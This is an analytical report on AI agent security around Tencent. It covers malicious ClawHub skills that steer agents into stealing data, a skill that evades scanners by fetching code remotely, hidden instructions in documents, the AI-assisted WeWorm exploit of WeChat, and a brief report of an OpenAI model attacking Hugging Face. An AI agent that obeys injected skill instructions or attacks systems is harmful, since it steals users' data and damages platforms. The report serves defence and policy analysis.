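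Even in a sandbox, users still have to decide what to install. Skills are add-on instructions for agents, and they sometimes come with code. A malicious skill may not need any code, because the agent follows its instructions. In early 2026, attackers uploaded data-stealing skills disguised as popular tools to ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* counts at least 1,184 malicious skills, 677 of them from one account. ClawHub removed the ones it found and began to screen new submissions.

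Tencent Zhuque Lab scanned the marketplace in April to see what remained. *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that 27,818 skills, or 74.6%, asked for network access, and that the 20 busiest publishers had released 5,422, or 12.9%. One account had published 955 in three months. The 50,000 in the title is imprecise, since those percentages imply totals of about 37,000 and 42,000. The percentages also show what skills can do, not how many do harm. The lab says that network access isn't the problem and worries more about skills that can both read files and send data out.

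Its best evidence is a single skill that had passed ClawHub's checks. The skill was presented as a recovery tool for distributed systems, but it fetched data from a remote server, decoded it and ran it, so the package that scanners checked never contained the harmful code. The attackers' server no longer responded, so the lab simulated its replies to show the whole attack. AI-Infra-Guard rated the skill high-risk because it assessed the fetching, decoding and running together. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, supports the broader finding. Between February and May it identified five malicious skills that the marketplace's new screening had not blocked.

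The lab published this article less than six weeks after Tencent began sponsoring OpenClaw, which counts against the suspicion that Tencent plays down the risks of agents it promotes. It is harder to dismiss the suspicion that Tencent, as a seller of security, exaggerates those risks, because the article ends by recommending Tencent's own scanning tool.

Scanners also disagree so much that any count of dangerous skills depends on the scanner used. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) cites an OpenClaw dataset of 67,453 skills checked by three kinds of scan. Of the skills that at least one scan flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. The lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, responded with a shared test of 5,520 cases. Cisco's scanner raised false alarms on 24% of safe skills, while NVIDIA's missed the largest number of malicious ones.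 The lab left AI-Infra-Guard out of that ranking and used it to compare the large models that can power it. The choice of model made a considerable difference, and with GPT-5.5 the false alarm rate was 18.67%.

Zhu said Tencent's security team works with outside suppliers of skills to check the risks. These checks could catch risks that an automatic scan misses, but WorkBuddy's platform already lists more than 200,000 skills, and a team can examine only a small share of them closely.

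Even checking a skill can expose private data, such as a price list. ClawHub's *AIG Scanner*, the marketplace's audit of a skill that runs Tencent's scanner, warns users to upload only the files they mean to scan and to keep the tool away from private documents, because the skill sends its work to a server. A scan may continue there after the request times out on the user's computer.

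## AI-assisted hacking and shared security standards

To break into ordinary software, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the designers never allowed. Both steps used to need rare skill. An expert reads the code or takes the finished program apart, guesses where it might mishandle strange input, makes it crash, and tries to use the crash to take control of it. Large models can now do much of the reading, guessing and retrying, on many programs at once.

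Security fixes can help attackers too. When a supplier releases a corrected version of its software, an attacker can compare it with the old one, see what changed and target people who haven't updated. AI models also speed up that comparison.

### Faster attacks and faster repairs

Yang Xiaoning, Huawei's global cybersecurity officer, said in September 2026 that attackers and defenders now compete over hours, while the industry takes about 43 days on average to repair a serious flaw. 崔 and 王 (2026) reported his speech in *从被动防御向主动协同、智能防御转变*. Faster attacks can increase exposure even if the number of flaws stays the same. For example, if attackers once needed 30 days to write an exploit and now need two, and both sides start on the same day, attackers have 41 days to use the exploit before the flaw is repaired, up from 13.

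Zhou Hongyi of 360 said that Anthropic's Mythos model had made finding flaws a hundred times faster, at less than a thousandth of the cost (赖 and 黄, 2026, *筑牢智能体发展安全防线*), but the article doesn't say what he was comparing Mythos with. Scientists with less commercial interest in the issue than Zhou are also worried. At a meeting in London in April 2026, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and others warned that groups with limited technical ability might acquire some state-level attack methods within a year (清华大学智能产业研究院, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*).

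Defenders can use the same models, and they have the advantage of being able to search their own source code before release. Microsoft's system of security agents found 16 previously unknown flaws in Windows networking and authentication, according to 凤凰网's *美国安全公司用AI发现微信内核存在严重漏铜* (2026).

Anthropic and Theorem Labs went further in October 2026 by having Claude write mathematical proofs about software. Unlike a test, which tries one input at a time, a proof can cover every possible input. Claude produced about 180 million lines of proof for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. 钛媒体 reported in *网络攻击愈发猖獗，防御方能否用AI扳回一城？* (2026) that the project found and fixed hundreds of bugs, including some that trillions of tests had missed. A proof is only as good as its statement of what the program should do, but this is the best evidence here that AI can fix flaws on a large scale as well as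 find them.

Attackers still have the advantage because they need only one unpatched flaw, while defenders have to fix every serious flaw, check that the fixes break nothing, and get them onto people's devices. AI helps least with distributing the fixes.

### Tong on AI-written code

Tong seems to have said little in public about hackers who use AI, or about using AI to stop them. Zhou has been much more outspoken. In September 2026 he told a forum in Tianjin that traditional defences could not keep up and that the industry should use models to control models, according to *周鸿祎呼吁网安行业尽快形成AI漏洞发现、自动化防御和智能体安全体系* (证券时报, 2026). Tencent's Cybersecurity Group had already co-published a report on AI and security in 2018. In its coverage of that report, Synced (2019) listed automated flaw-finding, malware generation and hacking among the threats.

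Tong said in June 2026 that AI now writes most of Tencent's code. Engineers guide and correct the AI from time to time and may spend more of their own time on design, according to 界面新闻's *腾讯高管：今年腾讯大部分代码都由AI生成* (2026).

In the October interview, besides the strain on testers, Tong mentioned that AI-generated code is not necessarily easy to manage without enough constraints. One example is WorkBuddy, which went through 100 major versions in seven months, about one every two days, according to 界面新闻's introduction to the interview. Small teams worked on separate features in parallel, and Tong said that merging their code was still a lot of work and that teams could disrupt one another's changes.

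If AI increases the amount of code programmers produce, testers may have to catch a larger share of flaws to keep more from reaching users. Suppose programmers introduce 1,000 flaws a year and testers catch 90%, so 100 reach users. If AI triples the amount of code and the rate of flaws stays the same, testers who still catch 90% let 300 through. To get back to 100, they would have to catch almost 97%. Tong gave no figures for flaws, so nobody outside Tencent can tell whether its testers are keeping up. AI can check code too, but a model may overlook the same mistakes when checking code as when writing it.

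### WeWorm

In the summer of 2026, researchers at Calif, a security company in Palo Alto, California, worked with AI to find a flaw in voice calls on Tencent's WeChat and build a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one victim to the next. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes it as a zero-click attack, meaning it succeeds without the victim opening, clicking or answering anything.

The flaw was a memory corruption error, in which a program writes data where it shouldn't and may then run an attacker's instructions. WeChat has to process some data from a caller before anyone answers, so the attack only needed the phone to ring. In the demonstration, an Android phone called an iPhone and took over its WeChat account within seconds. The iPhone then called a second Android phone and took over its account in the same way. With control of an account, the researchers could read and send messages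 and make calls in the victim's name.

Calif says it took about two days to find the flaw and write the first working exploit, and another week to build the worm. It estimates that a larger team would once have needed months. Calif's own timeline shows that its engineers learned of the flaw on 23 July, finished the first exploit on 30 July and had the polished worm on 11 August, 19 days after they started. The shorter figures presumably count working time. Tencent banned Calif's WeChat accounts for several days during that period, right after Calif had reported the flaw.

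The attack worked only if the caller was on the victim's friend list, and declining the call stopped that attempt. These limits offer little protection, because a worm calls from the accounts of friends it has already taken over and can call again at night. The exploit gave control of the WeChat account; controlling the whole phone would have required further flaws. Calif demonstrated the worm on three of its own phones, so how it would have spread among WeChat's 1.4 billion users is unknown.

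Calif says that AI can do most of the work, but that its own people chose the target and decided how to test it safely. This doesn't imply that a beginner could have built WeWorm. Calif sells security services, so it benefits from a frightening demonstration, but Tencent confirmed on 4 September that an attacker could use the flaw to run commands remotely.

Tencent received the report on 24 July and released corrected versions for Android and iPhone 28 days later, on 21 August. That was faster than the 43-day average that Yang cited. On 28 August Calif confirmed that Tencent had also blocked the exploit on its servers, which protected people who hadn't updated. Tencent took both measures before Calif handed over its working exploits on 3 September. But Calif had finished a worm ten days before the first corrected version came out, so a criminal who had found the flaw on the same day and worked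 as fast could have attacked users before then.

Tencent said it had found no evidence of real-world abuse and that users did not need to do anything, according to 凤凰网. The company is in the best position to know, because the calls depend on its servers, but outsiders can't check its claim. Pixel Magazine, in *Investigadores criam worm de WeChat com IA que se espalha por chamadas* (2026), criticized Tencent for publishing neither a security bulletin nor technical details of the fix. Calif is also withholding the details until a conference, which is reasonable while other messaging apps may have similar flaws, but Tencent could have published a short bulletin with dates and affected versions without helping attackers much.

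The case is relevant to Tong's worry about testers because it shows how quickly an outsider can now exploit a mistake they miss, though Calif's account does not connect the flaw with AI-written code.

### Limiting what Hy4 learns about hacking

Calif didn't name the models it used. Poireault (2026) reported in *Researchers Build WeChat Zero-Click Worm Hijacking Phones via Calls* that they included closed models from leading American labs and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company can monitor its closed model for misuse and cut off accounts, but it can't do either with an open-weight model it has released.

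Tencent faced that problem two months later with Hy4, an open-weight model it released on 4 November. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), Tencent limited the model's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content and filtered out exploit development, reverse engineering (taking finished software apart to see how it works) and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Tencent said it recognised the risks of advanced cyber and biological capabilities. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had limited its newest model's hacking ability the month before.

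The case for filtering is that it happens before release. A developer can also train a finished model to refuse requests for exploits, but the knowledge stays in the model, and anyone who downloads it can try to train the refusals away. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to supply it, which takes data, computing power and some expertise that a casual criminal may not have.

A capable group probably has the material and money to retrain a model on hacking knowledge that was filtered out. Manuals, old exploits and write-ups of past attacks are widely available, and retraining a finished model costs far less than building one. Some hacking ability may not require retraining. A model that is good at ordinary coding can infer a good deal about how code fails, and an agent can look up hacking techniques while it works. Filtering is therefore likely to delay skilled attackers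 less than unskilled ones, whom Calif and the scientists in London worry about most.

Tencent's announcement, as Reuters reported it, does not include measurements of either effect. Testers could measure both by retraining Hy4 and an unfiltered version of the same model on the same hacking material, then comparing how much training each needs to produce working exploits. If Hy4 matched the unfiltered model after a few hours of training on a rented computer, the filter would provide little protection.

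Filtering also has a drawback for defenders. Companies pay for penetration tests to find their own weaknesses, and analysts take malicious programs apart to learn what they do. When an OpenAI model attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to respond at the same speed, according to 胡定坤 (2026), in *防范AI网络攻击，规则与技术要“两手抓”*. A model that knows little about attacks might have helped less. Defenders can choose other models, but so can attackers, so filtering is more useful if other developers do it too, and Moonshot's decision is a start.

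### What Tong has asked for

Tong doesn't seem to have called for an industry standard for that kind of coordination. The closest he came was in October 2026, when he recommended the Model Context Protocol and opened WorkBuddy to agents and messaging software from other suppliers. This was mainly a call for products to work together. He did not specify what security checks they should share, who should run them or what attack data companies should exchange.

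Others in the industry called for cooperation more directly. At the September forum, Yang called for shared defences and a common understanding of AI risks, and Miao Shouye of the phone company China Unicom wanted to break down barriers between industries so that they could detect and handle attacks together. Tencent has made similar appeals as a company. Tencent Security's brochure describes the CSS summit as a permanent platform for the industry to cooperate on security.

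### What China already has

China has several sets of rules and standards, and they differ mainly in whether anyone has to follow them.

| Rule or standard | Binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling rules for AI-made content | Yes, since September 2025 | The internet regulator and other authorities |
| Basic security requirements for agents | Planned as mandatory | Regulators, once it takes effect |
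| National series on connecting agents | No, guidance | No compulsory check |
| Industry pact on agents | No | The signatories themselves |
| CAICT framework | No | Nobody |
| Tencent's principles for agent security | Only within Tencent | Tencent |

The labelling rules require companies that generate content with AI to put a visible or audible label on material that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's data. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden label and tell users when something is or may be AI-made. Tencent has both duties because Yuanbao generates content and WeChat distributes it. As with deepfake fraud, the rules help mostly with honest users.

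The planned agent standard could affect Tencent more. According to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜欣, 2026), China's standards authority approved the project in July 2026 under the internet regulator's supervision. The standard covers agents offered to the public and addresses leaks, excessive permissions, misuse of tools and agents that depart from what the user intended. It is supposed to set requirements that laboratories can test and regulators can use to decide what may enter the market. The lead drafters are China Mobile, a state standards institute and the national computer emergency centre. Tencent isn't among them, though it may contribute in a lesser role. WeChat's agent would presumably have to comply, while the company edition of WorkBuddy might fall outside the scope.

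The GB/Z 185—2026 series on connecting agents came out shortly before. 祝 (2026) reported in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* that the series sets out how an agent proves its identity, describes what it can do, finds other agents and calls tools. Tong's open WorkBuddy needs something like this, because a company can't sensibly authorise an outside agent without knowing whose it is. But an agent that has proved its identity can still obey an instruction hidden in a document. The series is one of 146 national AI standards projects, so more requirements are on the way.

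CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, published a framework in January 2026 to guide companies in managing AI risks. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) argues that AI security is harder to test than conventional security and that defences are still exploratory. That is a good reason to begin with guidance, since a detailed mandatory rule could lock in today's weak methods.

Tencent's clearest contribution to common rules is the pact on agents announced in Wuzhen in November 2026. Tencent, CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba and 16 other organisations launched the pact, which covers both trust between agents and the infrastructure that connects them, according to 人民网's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). It is a "self-discipline" pact, so it relies on competing companies to comply voluntarily. Tencent has also contributed working tools, and its Zhuque Lab says it has helped NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft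 and the Linux community fix serious flaws, and that those organisations have publicly acknowledged the help.

### Who should write the standards

Large suppliers are tempted to write standards that describe what they sell, and Tencent's own principles show how easily this can happen. In September, Zhu Dianjun set out four sensible requirements for agent security: companies should know what systems they have ("visible"), limit permissions ("controllable"), check outside suppliers ("trustworthy") and keep an audit trail ("traceable"). According to Zhao's report of the speech, Zhu then named five Tencent products built around these requirements, including a firewall for models and a security gateway for agents. A standard that required every company to have a firewall and a gateway would benefit Tencent even if they stopped few attacks.

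Tencent's competitors have similar interests. In July 2026, Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi An Xin, proposed that government bodies, companies and operators of critical infrastructure spend at least 15% of their technology budgets on security (阳, 2026, *智能体入场 数字经济迎来一场“主体革命”*). The rule would be easy to check and would bring his industry a lot of money, but companies could meet it without spending the money well.

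The argument for including large suppliers is that they see the attacks. Qi An Xin's magazine *2024 北京网络安全大会专刊* (2024) predicted that giants would dominate security in the AI era because smaller firms lack data, practical experience and computing power. Qi An Xin is an interested party, but its point about data is hard to dispute. For example, only Tencent can search its servers for signs that someone used the WeChat flaw before Calif did. A committee without such companies would have to guess which attacks are common and which defences fail.

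Because suppliers hold the data, there is good reason to have them give evidence, but much less reason to let them decide what counts as passing. The academic tests of Zhuque Lab's scanner suggest a better division of work. Tencent supplied the tool, and outsiders measured its errors, which were considerable. A standard could divide the work in the same way by setting a required result, such as a limit on how often hidden instructions succeed against an agent, and having independent laboratories test for it. Suppliers could then use any product that met the standard.

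A standard on how companies handle reports of security flaws would be the most revealing one for Tencent to support, because it would not help sell products and would bind Tencent itself. It might require companies to reply promptly, protect researchers' accounts while the researchers investigate, and publish a bulletin after fixing the flaw. In the WeChat case, Tencent fixed the flaw reasonably quickly, but it banned the people who reported it and, according to Calif's timeline, took a month to tell them it was assessing the problem.
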